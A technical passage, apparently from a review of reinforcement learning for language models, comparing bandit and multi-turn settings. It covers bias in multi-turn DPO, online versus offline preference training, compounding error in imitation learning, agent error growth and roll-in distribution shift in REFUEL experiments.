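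Luck averages zero for each action, but more data does not remove the bias it causes. Xiong and colleagues conclude that in chats with a person or another model, the DPO objective is biased and does not lead to the best policy. They also show that, with a probability of at least 90%, the luck in a trajectory is no larger than four times the square root of its summed variances. If every turn is equally uncertain, the bound for sixteen random user replies is four times the bound for one. The bias should therefore be small when the user's replies barely affect what happens next, and larger when the session depends on them.

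Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to estimate V, then using it to correct each comparison for luck. This would give up much of DPO's simplicity, and they left it for future work. The method in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* also learns a value-like function, a Q-function defined by preferences instead of rewards. The paper proves that the method converges to a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no rival policy can beat on average once the penalty is included. REFUEL, discussed below under distribution shift, predicts differences in future reward. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) objects to learning from whole dialogues because collecting comparisons between pairs of long conversations is often unrealistic.

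In a bandit setting, a policy's log-ratios can replace a reward model exactly. This also holds in sequential tasks, provided that transitions are deterministic and the compared trajectories start in the same state and run to the end. An agent that uses a calculator or runs self-contained code can meet these conditions, but a tutor talking to a student cannot.

### Same optimum, different results

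Even when a policy can replace a reward model, training a reward model may still produce a better policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines two ways of training a policy on the same comparisons. Offline training fits the policy to them directly. Online training fits a reward model to them, generates new replies with the policy, and uses the reward model's scores to improve the policy.

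Training a policy directly on human comparisons provably has the same optimal policies as training it against a reward model learned from those comparisons, if the reward model can express exactly the rewards that policies can express through their log-probabilities. This holds for any number of comparisons, whatever replies they cover. The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum and, when there is a reference policy, that the policy model can represent the best policies. It treats a reply as a sequence of tokens with deterministic transitions. The result makes sense because the reward model learns only from the original comparisons, so its scores for new replies add no human judgements.

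In practice, online training did better. Swamy and colleagues trained open language models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. The policy and the reward model started from the same network and learned from the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO used the best and the worst as a new pair. Offline and online training both used DPO with identical settings, so only the training pairs differed. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO won more often than offline DPO, by a roughly constant 10 to 12 percentage points as the number of comparisons varied.

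Swamy and colleagues then considered several explanations for the difference.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it as the full explanation |
|---|---|
| New samples are informative in themselves | The reward model that labels them learned only from the old comparisons |
| Online training stays closer to the reference policy | Both arms used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
| Extra examples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the online training set barely changed the win rate |
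| Reward models make better use of varied data | With data from a single policy, online training still improved a policy already trained offline |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar replies | They were also more accurate on familiar ones, which leaves the cause open |

Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation for the advantage of online training is a generation-verification gap, meaning that solutions are easier to check than to produce. A reward model for maze routes only has to identify those that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy must choose the right direction in every cell. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, the reward model will become accurate sooner than a policy trained on the same data. Online training then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, rather than all possible policies. In support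 of this explanation, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy.

This advantage should disappear when the horizon H is 1. The best policy is then the normalised exponential of the reward, so neither is simpler than the other. With more steps, turning a reward into a policy requires planning.

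### Two-word summaries

To test this, Swamy and colleagues repeated the experiment with two-word summaries, capped at five tokens. Online DPO now improved the win rate by only about 1 point, as the explanation predicts. But the repeat also differed from the original experiment in at least one other way.

The drop from 10–12 points to 1 overstates how much the effect shrank because the figures measure different things. The larger figure compares online and offline training that started from the same supervised model. The smaller one is the gain from adding a round of online training to a policy that had already finished offline training. At full length, the added round produced a clear improvement, so the effect probably did shrink, but the published figures don't show by how much.

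The source of the comparisons changed too. People had compared the full-length summaries, whereas GPT-4o both wrote and ranked the two-word ones. In one full-length run, GPT-4o instead ranked summaries written by the supervised model. Online training that started from the supervised model only matched offline DPO in that run, but the added round still helped, so GPT-4o's rankings alone cannot explain why the gain nearly disappeared. The run did not test the effect of having GPT-4o write the summaries. Two-word summaries may also differ little in quality.

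Even a two-word summary is more than one action. The experiment cut the horizon from 53 tokens to 5, but every episode lasted one turn, so it provides no evidence about conversations or random transitions.

A second test kept the summaries long but used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. A reward model would have to memorise the reference for each post, and a policy that had memorised it could reproduce it directly. Online training did not improve the score, but another pass of offline training raised it slightly, so the policy had not reached a ceiling. A long horizon therefore does not guarantee that online training will help if the reward is as complicated as the policy.

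*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison of policies and reward models, using a proof. The paper analyzes how accurately n comparisons can determine a reward that depends on only k of d features. In a linear bandit, where the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy and the reward model have the same best weights and need the same amount of data. With two tokens, the policy's choice of the first token must also reflect the value of what comes next. That value depends on both the reward and the reference policy's token probabilities, so it can depend on all d features even when the reward depends on only a few.

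In their two-token example, any estimator for the DPO policy has an error of at least order d/n once n reaches roughly d² comparisons. A reward model restricted to few features can reduce its error to about k log(d)/n. With d = 1,000 features, of which k = 10 matter, that is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. This is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' theorem because, under the restriction, the reward model and the policy no longer cover the same set of rewards. The proof treats the second token's weights as known and does not extend directly to three or more tokens. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that the linear-bandit finding, that DPO needs no more data than a reward model, *broke* at a horizon of two tokens.

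A separate reward model can also make the result worse. Shi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the policy network is flexible enough but the reward model is too limited to express the true reward. When only the policy network is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and online DPO cannot always match it. They tested both predictions in small experiments, freezing parts of a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to limit it, and the results agreed.

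Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a DPO-trained policy can learn to judge replies accurately without learning to write good ones. It can rank every correct reply above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct replies rises by no more than a fixed factor, so a tiny probability can remain tiny. They therefore dispute one version of the generation-verification explanation, in which such a policy judges less accurately than a separate reward model because it must also learn to write good replies.

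They demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A one-billion-parameter model trained in the style of DPO told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, but generated no correct routes itself. A separate reward model told them apart with 98.0% accuracy.

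Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of DPO-style reward models to their dependence on exact wording. Raising the score of one reply may not raise the score of a paraphrase, and may even lower it. In their tests, these models did worse than separate reward models when replies were paraphrased or translated, but about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. This is another possible reason why Swamy and colleagues' reward models were more accurate, and it does not obviously depend on the horizon. The Hamiltonian result does not support using DPO to train agents, because a policy that recognises good solutions but never produces them is useless for the task.

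### Whether the gap grows over many turns

Swamy and colleagues predict that online training will have an even larger advantage in multi-turn conversations and agent tasks, which require more planning. A direct test would be to train the same models on the same comparisons, online and offline, while varying the number of turns. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and the nearest results from 2026 are mixed.

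*Multi²* (2026) comes closest to a direct test, although it grouped tasks by difficulty rather than horizon. It added online reinforcement learning to an agent already trained offline for ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science tasks. Performance improved on easy and medium tasks but stayed about level on hard ones. If harder tasks need more planning, they should have improved more. Gains were larger on tasks unlike those in training, which suggests that online practice helped the agent correct mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

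Two other methods did well with fixed data. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) trains the agent, at each step of an expert's trajectory, to prefer the expert's action to one the agent proposes in the same situation. It beat reinforcement-learning and preference-learning baselines on three benchmarks covering tool use, customer service and web browsing, without running the agent in the environment during training. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) compares two versions of a method that uses successful trajectories to work out which steps mattered. The version with a fixed set of successes did better than the one that relied on the agent's own attempts. An agent that never solves a task has no successes of its own to learn from, and this is likely to happen more often in long tasks. Both methods start from good trajectories, which an ordinary set of comparisons may not contain, so their success does not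 refute the prediction.

Some evidence supports a mechanism that could make the gap grow. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared agents before and after online training on command-line and tool-use tasks. The original model gave the trained agent's individual actions about the same probability as its own, but gave the trained agent's whole trajectories a much lower probability. This difference remained when the trajectories were of similar length. Fixed data collected from the original model would therefore probably include few trajectories like those that online training reaches. The study did not train an agent offline, so it cannot show whether offline training would have done worse. The prediction that the advantage of online training grows with the number of turns is *not tested*.

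## How small errors add up over a long task

Two policies can choose almost the same action in every situation and still produce very different trajectories. Researchers first analysed this problem, called compounding error, in imitation learning, which trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each demonstrated situation as a separate example and trains the policy to predict the expert's action. The demonstrations contain only situations that the expert reached, so a mistake can take the policy into a situation it wasn't trained on, where another mistake is more likely.

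### From one slip to many

Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action 1% of the time, and each step that goes wrong costs 1. In a bandit setting, the expected cost of an episode is 0.01. Over 100 environment steps, the cost depends on what happens after a slip. If the policy recovers at once, the total is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the first slip spoils that step and every later one, step t goes well only when the policy has not slipped by then, which has a probability of 0.99^t. The expected number of spoiled steps is then

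(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99^100) ≈ 37

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss from behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the horizon, H. Let ε be the policy's average error rate in the situations the expert visits, and suppose the loss at each step is at most 1. The policy leaves the expert's path with probability at most εH, and leaving it adds at most H to the total loss, so the policy's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most εH². The table compares this bound with the two cases above.

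| Horizon (environment steps) | Each slip costs one step | First slip spoils the rest | Quadratic bound (εH²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

Errors can grow quadratically with the length of a task. With a 0.1% chance of a slip at each step and no recovery, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps raises the expected number of wrong steps from 4.9 to 18.8, nearly four times as many.

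### An expert who corrects the policy

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because they still omit the situations that follow a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which collects those situations from the policy itself. DAgger first trains a policy on demonstrations and lets it act. The expert then labels each situation the policy reached with the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these labeled situations to the data, retrains the policy and repeats.

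The resulting policy's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most about uεH, plus a constant. ε is the error rate that the best single policy could achieve on the situations collected during training, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover quickly from every mistake, u is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with the horizon H. If one mistake can spoil the rest of the episode, u can be as large as H and the bound is quadratic again.

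DAgger also needs an expert who can answer questions throughout training, and the number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to uH. The learning algorithm must have "no regret", meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. A small ε is harder to achieve than in behaviour cloning, because the policy must do well in situations that earlier policies' mistakes created.

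Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track from which the kart could fall. A policy cloned from a human expert's laps didn't improve with more laps, since most were very similar and didn't teach it how to recover. DAgger's policy stopped falling after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so it never demonstrated how to get free.

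### Copying whole trajectories

The quadratic bound assumes a fixed error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead assume a fixed number of demonstrations and prove that behaviour cloning can then do much better than the bound suggested.

The older analysis counts wrong actions. Foster and colleagues use log loss, which depends on how much probability the policy π gives to each action a that the expert took in situation x:

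log loss = sum of log(1/π(a|x)) over all demonstrated steps

Language models already learn to predict text by minimising log loss. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the policy with the lowest log loss makes the complete demonstrations most probable. The environment's randomness doesn't affect which policy that is, because the transition probabilities are the same for every policy.

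A standard result about this kind of fitting limits the squared Hellinger distance, D², between the policy's distribution of trajectories and the expert's. This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no trajectories in common. Suppose there are n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

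If the expert is deterministic and the total reward of an episode always lies between 0 and R, the learned policy's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most 4R × D², where D is the Hellinger distance between the distributions of episodes the two policies produce. Foster and colleagues use this to bound the shortfall by 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of demonstrations and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most 8.5% of R, whether an episode has ten steps or ten thousand, because the bound does not depend on the horizon.

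Errors do not multiply in this proof because it uses the chance that the policy and the expert ever disagree during an episode. They follow the same path until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting and can be estimated from expert demonstrations alone. An episode with a disagreement can lose at most R.

The earlier arithmetic still holds. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a slip, 63% of hundred-step episodes contain at least one. Foster and colleagues' theorem limits the proportion of episodes that contain any slip, so slips must either become rarer per step as tasks get longer or cluster in a few episodes. If only 1% of hundred-step episodes contain a slip, an average of at most one step per episode is spoiled, even when the first slip spoils everything after it.

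The guarantee has exact conditions, and the horizon returns when some of them fail.

| Condition | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| The total reward stays within a fixed range R | If every step can earn up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with the horizon |
| The expert is deterministic | If every step can earn up to 1, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H² |
| The policy shares its parameters across steps | With a separate policy for each step, log\|Π\| grows with H, which adds another factor of H |
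| The candidate policies include the expert's | If the best candidate still errs at a rate of ε per step, counting errors can cost about RHε |

In the last case, log loss remains independent of the horizon only if some candidate policy comes close to the expert over whole trajectories, which requires more than a low error rate per step. With a stochastic expert, the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with H if the task is recoverable, meaning that no single action changes the expected return by more than a constant.

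A loss that counts errors can work as well as log loss when training finds a deterministic policy that matches every demonstrated action. If training falls short of the best fit by ε, the policy can lose about RHε in reward with a loss that counts errors, but only about Rε with log loss.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, when a policy shares parameters across steps, no interactive method can improve on their rate for every set of candidate policies, even if each mistake is easy to recover from. DAgger can still help in particular cases. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task where the expert's first action is very hard to predict but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. Behaviour cloning needs many demonstrations because it must learn the difficult first step, while DAgger can concentrate on the correction.

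Their experiments come close to a matched test, although the shortest horizon was 50 environment steps instead of one. They trained policies to control a simulated walking figure and to play the Atari game Beamrider, varying the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaling the total reward to keep it constant. As the horizon grew, the shortfall barely changed for the walker and decreased slightly for Beamrider. But when a language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, its results got worse as the sequences got longer. The expert's network also appeared to become more complex as the sequences grew, so the longer task was itself harder to learn.

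### Actions on a continuous scale

A language model's next token either matches the expert's or does not, but a robot's action can be slightly off, such as turning a wheel by 31.5 degrees instead of 31.4. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such small differences can grow exponentially.

The tasks in the proof look easy. The expert is deterministic and acts similarly in similar states. The system is also stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both without control and under the expert's control. Even so, a learner with a smooth, deterministic policy can predict the expert's actions accurately on the demonstrated states and still do much worse in use. Over H steps, its error in use can be at least about 1.05^H times its training error, until it reaches a fixed cap. Ignoring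 constants, that factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations don't show which system the learner faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the demonstrated states must therefore destabilise one of the systems. In that system, each small error produces a larger one at the next step. If the learner were given a description of how the system responds to its actions, it could choose only policies that keep the system stable.

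This result differs from Foster and colleagues' in whether the learner can match the expert's action exactly. A good policy does so most of the time when the set of actions is finite, but almost never when actions are continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which n observations are enough to predict the expert's action to within about 1/n, but the prediction never matches it exactly. The Hellinger distance then stays at its maximum, so a bound based on it is useless. Rounding the actions to a finite set doesn't solve the problem, because the rounding error can grow exponentially.

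The simulated walker also had continuous actions, and its results did not worsen over 500 steps. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to the worst tasks of this kind.

Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways to avoid exponential error growth. A policy can commit to a short sequence of actions at once, or choose actions at random in a way that depends on the state, as the diffusion models common in robotics do. On a system built to be difficult, ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved it further. Doing nothing eventually beat all the learned policies, because the system was stable on its own. Behaviour cloning also avoids the problem if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. But if the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations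 can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

In a bandit setting, a small imitation error in training leads to a similarly small loss in use. In sequential tasks, this finding *held under a stated condition*. Either the learner must be able to match the expert's actions exactly, under Foster and colleagues' conditions, or an expert must correct the learner in a task where it can recover from mistakes.

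### Learning a reward instead of copying actions

Inferring a reward from the same demonstrations does not by itself prevent compounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bound depends on the form of the final policy, not on how the learner found it, so it also applies to inverse reinforcement learning without further access to the environment. It applies even when the learner knows the true reward.

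Errors can add up more slowly when the learner has access to the environment. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains this using moments, which are averages of some quantity over a policy's trajectories, such as the number of steps a car spends off the road. The learner doesn't know the true reward, so it considers a class of possible rewards that includes it. It runs its own policy, finds the reward that most clearly separates its trajectories from the expert's, and adjusts the policy to reduce that difference. Once no reward in the class separates them by more than ε per step on average, the true reward can't either. The policy's return then falls short of the expert's by at most an amount of order εH, compared with εH² for behaviour cloning in the worst case.

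For example, suppose a wrong first action sends the agent over a cliff, where it loses 1 on each of 100 steps, and that the measured error averages 0.1% per step under both behaviour cloning and reward matching. Behaviour cloning measures error only in situations the expert reaches, so a policy that errs only at the first step can do so 10% of the time and still average 0.1% over the 100 steps. Its expected loss is 10. Reward matching also counts every step the agent spends at the bottom as an error, so the same average allows only a 0.1% chance of falling, and the expected loss is 0.1.

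This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result. Swamy and colleagues compare the losses possible at a fixed measured error, while Foster and colleagues study how small the error becomes after n demonstrations.

Reward matching requires the learner to act in the real environment or an accurate simulator during training, and the search can be much harder than in behaviour cloning. In a task with three actions at each of 20 steps, where every sequence leads to a different state, there are about 3.5 billion possible trajectories, while behaviour cloning involves only 20 separate choices between three actions. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, behaviour cloning matched the expert when it had enough demonstrations, but on HalfCheetah, a running robot, reward matching reached a strong policy with far fewer.

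Reward matching also doesn't make mistakes recoverable. Swamy and colleagues prove that where recovery is impossible, a fixed error rate in a single state can still produce a performance gap that grows with the square of the horizon. To keep the measured difference small in such a task, the policy must make mistakes less often as the horizon grows. The guarantee also covers only the policy's performance in the environment where it trained. The learned reward may still be one of the many wrong rewards that explain the same behaviour.

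### When length is not the obstacle

If the agent observes its rewards and can practise, a long-horizon task doesn't necessarily require many more episodes than a bandit setting. Researchers had conjectured that a long horizon would multiply the number of episodes by H, even with the total reward capped at 1. One method disproved this but took exponential time to run. The later algorithm behind Zhang and colleagues' regret bound, described above, runs in polynomial time.

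With S states and A actions, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best possible return after on the order of SA/ε² + S²A/ε episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. A contextual bandit already requires about SA/ε² episodes. For 20 states, 5 actions and ε = 0.01, the bandit term is 1,000,000 and the additional S²A/ε term is 200,000, ignoring constants. Longer episodes take more steps to run, but the number of episodes needed hardly changes.

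Zanette and Brunskill (2018), in *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs*, isolate the effect of lasting mistakes by analysing an algorithm for sequential tasks in long episodes where actions do not affect the next state. The algorithm is not given this information. In a general sequential task, the main term of its regret bound is H√(SAT), where H is the horizon and T is the total number of steps. In this setting, that term falls to √(SAT), which matches the best possible rate for a contextual bandit up to logarithmic factors. A mistake reduces only the immediate reward because it can't lead to bad states later. The horizon still affects smaller terms, which can be large if some contexts are very rare.

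The bandit finding about how many episodes an agent needs therefore *held under a stated condition*. The total reward must stay within a fixed range, the transition rule must be the same at every step, and the number of states must be finite and small enough that the extra term does not dominate.

### Error growth in language-model agents

A common estimate of a language-model agent's chance of finishing a task assumes that every step succeeds independently with the same probability p, and that one mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes t steps with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, its chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9% after about 693. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore let an agent finish much longer tasks.

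Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether accuracy stays constant over a long task. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each with an assigned number. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, when the best model tested, with 32 billion parameters, answered without reasoning first, its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though earlier mistakes in the total did not count against later turns.

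To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones. Accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a history of correct answers, so the length of the text was no longer a serious problem for them, but they too did worse after mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict likely text tend to continue a pattern of errors. The cloned kart instead failed because its training data contained no situations like the ones it got into.

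Prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning did not remove this effect. Qwen3 thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer, did not show it, even when all their previous answers were wrong. Their training may have taught them to complete the task instead of continuing the text. They also could not see their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each turn more independent. In other models, removing old turns from the history reduced the effect, but asking the models to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

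Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, whereas the models tested without written reasoning managed no more than six. These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task, with one correct procedure and no credit for repairing a mistake. But Sinha and colleagues found the same sensitivity to past errors in more realistic agent tasks, including online shopping.

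Mistakes may also cluster at particular steps instead of occurring at random. *LEAD* (2026) finds that a model that is consistently wrong on even one step of a long puzzle has almost no chance of solving it, even though the model remains competent at the other steps. A majority vote over several attempts does not help, because most of them contain the same mistake.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It concludes that agents tend either to do fine or to go badly off course, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. If so, an average error rate is a poor guide to success. An agent that averages one slip per hundred steps completes 37% of hundred-step tasks without a slip if its slips are independent. If the same number of slips came in groups of ten,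 with each group confined to one task, it would complete 90% without a slip.

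## Distribution shift in multi-turn preference training

A chatbot trained on human preferences can fail the same way the cloned kart driver did, because its training examples usually begin partway through a conversation it didn't take part in.

### Turning a conversation into a single reply

Developers usually prepare dialogue data by treating everything before a conversation's last reply as context and training only on that reply. A five-turn conversation then looks like a bandit problem with a long prompt, so any single-turn method can use it. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2025) points out that the developers of DPO treated Anthropic's multi-turn helpfulness dialogues this way.

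In multi-turn training, the context can include replies that the model in training did not write. The part of an episode that leads up to the point where training takes place is called the roll-in. If another policy produced the roll-in, the model practises continuing that policy's conversations but must later continue its own. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes the same mismatch in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model. When developers reuse stored teacher conversations, the student trains on the teacher's conversation histories, which may differ from those the student would produce.

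Suppose the stored sessions in the two-turn tutoring example come from a tutor who always tells. The second turn then always begins with a stuck student, for whom telling earns 1 and asking earns 0, so a model trained on last replies learns to tell. If it also tells on turn one, it earns 2 per session, whereas the best policy asks first and earns 2.6 on average.

The stored sessions contain no ready students, so the model cannot learn from them how to respond to one. Collecting new sessions would not be enough, because a model that tells first will keep encountering stuck students. Training also has to cover the opening reply and give the model credit for what happens on the second turn.

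Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, bound how much a change of policy can alter the expected return. Let ε be the average difference between the new and old policies' reply probabilities at each turn, measured in the old policy's conversations and summed over all possible replies. If each turn's reward has a size of at most R, the return over H turns can change by at most

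Rε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = RεH(H + 1)/2

The bound is 15Rε for five turns and 55Rε for ten. This quadratic growth depends on there being a reward at every turn. If the only reward comes at the end, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same argument gives a bound of RεH, which grows linearly. The bound also covers changes in either direction, so it does not imply that last-turn training will do badly. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) reports good results for carefully designed preference training in medicine and coding, but often little benefit or even harm from general RLHF on multi-turn benchmarks.

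### Predicting differences in final reward

Gao and colleagues designed REFUEL to train on the model's own conversations and to give each reply credit for what follows. The current policy first talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. From that shared beginning, it writes two alternative replies and continues each conversation to the end. A reward model scores the two complete conversations. REFUEL then adjusts the policy to make the following difference as close to zero as possible, by minimising its average square:

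(1/η) × [log(π(y|s)/π_t(y|s)) − log(π(y'|s)/π_t(y'|s))] − (r − r')

Here s is the shared beginning, y and y' are the two replies, and r and r' are the final scores. π_t is the current policy, π is the new one, and η controls how far an update can move the policy.

The bracketed part resembles DPO's formula, and the normalising constant cancels for the same reason. The difference in final scores is a noisy estimate of the difference in Q-values, because each continuation is one sample of what might follow the reply.

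Suppose the tutor tosses a coin on turn one and then takes the better action on turn two. Asking first leads to a final reward of 3 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, while telling first always leads to 2. The difference in final reward is +1 in 80% of pairs and −1 in 20%. Predicting the average difference, 0.6, minimizes the squared error, and this equals the difference between the Q-values of 2.6 and 2. With η = 1, one exact update raises the probability of asking first from 50% to 65%. Randomness in users' responses biases DPO but averages out in REFUEL, although REFUEL needs a numerical score for each conversation instead of only a choice between two.

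Gao and colleagues' theorem extends an earlier result for REBEL, a single-turn method that also predicts differences in reward. After T updates, at least one of the resulting policies has an expected return that falls short of a chosen comparison policy's by at most the order of

H/√T + H√(C_s × C_y × ε)

In this formula, ε is the average squared error of REFUEL's predictions on its training conversations. C_y is the largest factor by which the comparison policy is more likely to give any reply than the policies being trained. C_s is the same factor for reaching any context. In a bandit setting, C_s is 1 because the policy doesn't affect how often a context arrives. In a conversation, C_s can be very large if a better policy reaches exchanges that the current one rarely reaches. The guarantee is then weak, even when every prediction on the training conversations is accurate.

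### Where REFUEL's advantage came from

The main experiment started from the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user, and the opening prompts came from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks. For testing, each trained model held five-turn conversations with the simulated user, starting from 500 unseen prompts. GPT-4 compared these conversations with the original model's at each turn, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

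Gao and colleagues varied the sources of the earlier turns and the compared replies, as well as which turns they trained on. The table gives average win rates over the five turns for DPO, REBEL and RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each reply with others to the same prompt. REFUEL uses REBEL's update, so its result is listed in the REBEL column.

| Earlier turns | Compared replies | Turns trained | DPO | RLOO | REBEL |
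|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Stored | Last | 45.8% | 46.4% | 46.7% |
| Stored | New | Last | 51.6% | 44.3% | 51.5% |
| New | New | Last | 53.7% | 48.0% | 54.2% |
| Stored | New | All | 52.7% | 50.2% | 54.2% |
| New | New | All | – | – | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

DPO's win rate rose from 45.8% with entirely stored data to 53.7% with entirely new conversations. Most of that gain, 5.9 points, came from letting the model write its own last replies while the earlier turns still came from storage, which would also be possible in a bandit setting. Replacing the earlier turns (the roll-in) with new ones added the other 2.0 points.

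The REBEL column shows the effects of the roll-in and of optimising later reward separately. New roll-ins added 2.7 points when only the last turn was trained and 2.5 when every turn was. Training every turn on the final reward added 2.7 points with stored roll-ins and 2.4 with new ones. Each change therefore accounts for about half of REFUEL's 5.1-point advantage over REBEL with stored histories. REFUEL's figure is from its second round of training, but it had already reached 56.3% after the first.

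These effects are small compared with the uncertainty. The standard error of one win rate from 500 conversations is about 2.2 points. Averaging over five turns reduces it, but by less than averaging over five separate sets of conversations would.

The differences between methods are clearer turn by turn.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, stored roll-in, last turn | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
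| REBEL, new roll-in, last turn | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| REBEL, stored roll-in, all turns | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| REFUEL | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 70.4% | 66.4% | 61.0% | 53.0% | 55.4% |

REBEL with stored histories gave the best opening replies of the four trained models, but by turn four it did no better than the model it started from. REFUEL's win rate rose slightly over the conversation, and on the last two turns it was ahead of a model almost nine times its size. At turn five, REBEL with stored histories trailed REFUEL by 10.2 points, and using new roll-ins without training earlier turns closed 9.4 points of that gap.

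Distribution shift would produce this pattern, but so would the difference in conversation length between the two training sets. Of the stored conversations used for last-turn training, 54% had only one turn and 3% had five, while the simulated conversations were spread evenly over one to five turns. More than half of the training for REBEL with stored histories was therefore on opening replies, compared with a fifth for REBEL with new roll-ins. That alone could make it better at turn one and worse at turn five. A fairer test would use the same mix of conversation lengths for both.

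In a second experiment, the user's questions came from existing dialogues in a fixed order, whatever the chatbot said, so only the chatbot's own earlier replies could shift the context. On UltraInteract, REBEL's last-turn training won 70.4% of comparisons when it used stored roll-ins and 73.4% when it used new ones, while REFUEL won 79.6%. Optimising later reward therefore added about twice as much as switching to new roll-ins. On Anthropic's dialogues, the corresponding figures were 79.6%, 80.2% and 82.8%, so switching to new roll-ins made almost no difference.

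Training every turn from stored histories, which had helped in the main experiment, reduced REBEL's win rate on UltraInteract to 34.4%. RLOO's win rate was 33.3%, compared with 67.2% under last-turn training. The reward model's scores also fell sharply, so GPT-4's preferences cannot explain the drop. On Anthropic's dialogues, neither method collapsed under the same procedure. The cause is unclear, but the result shows that optimising later reward can greatly reduce performance when the model being trained did not generate the histories.

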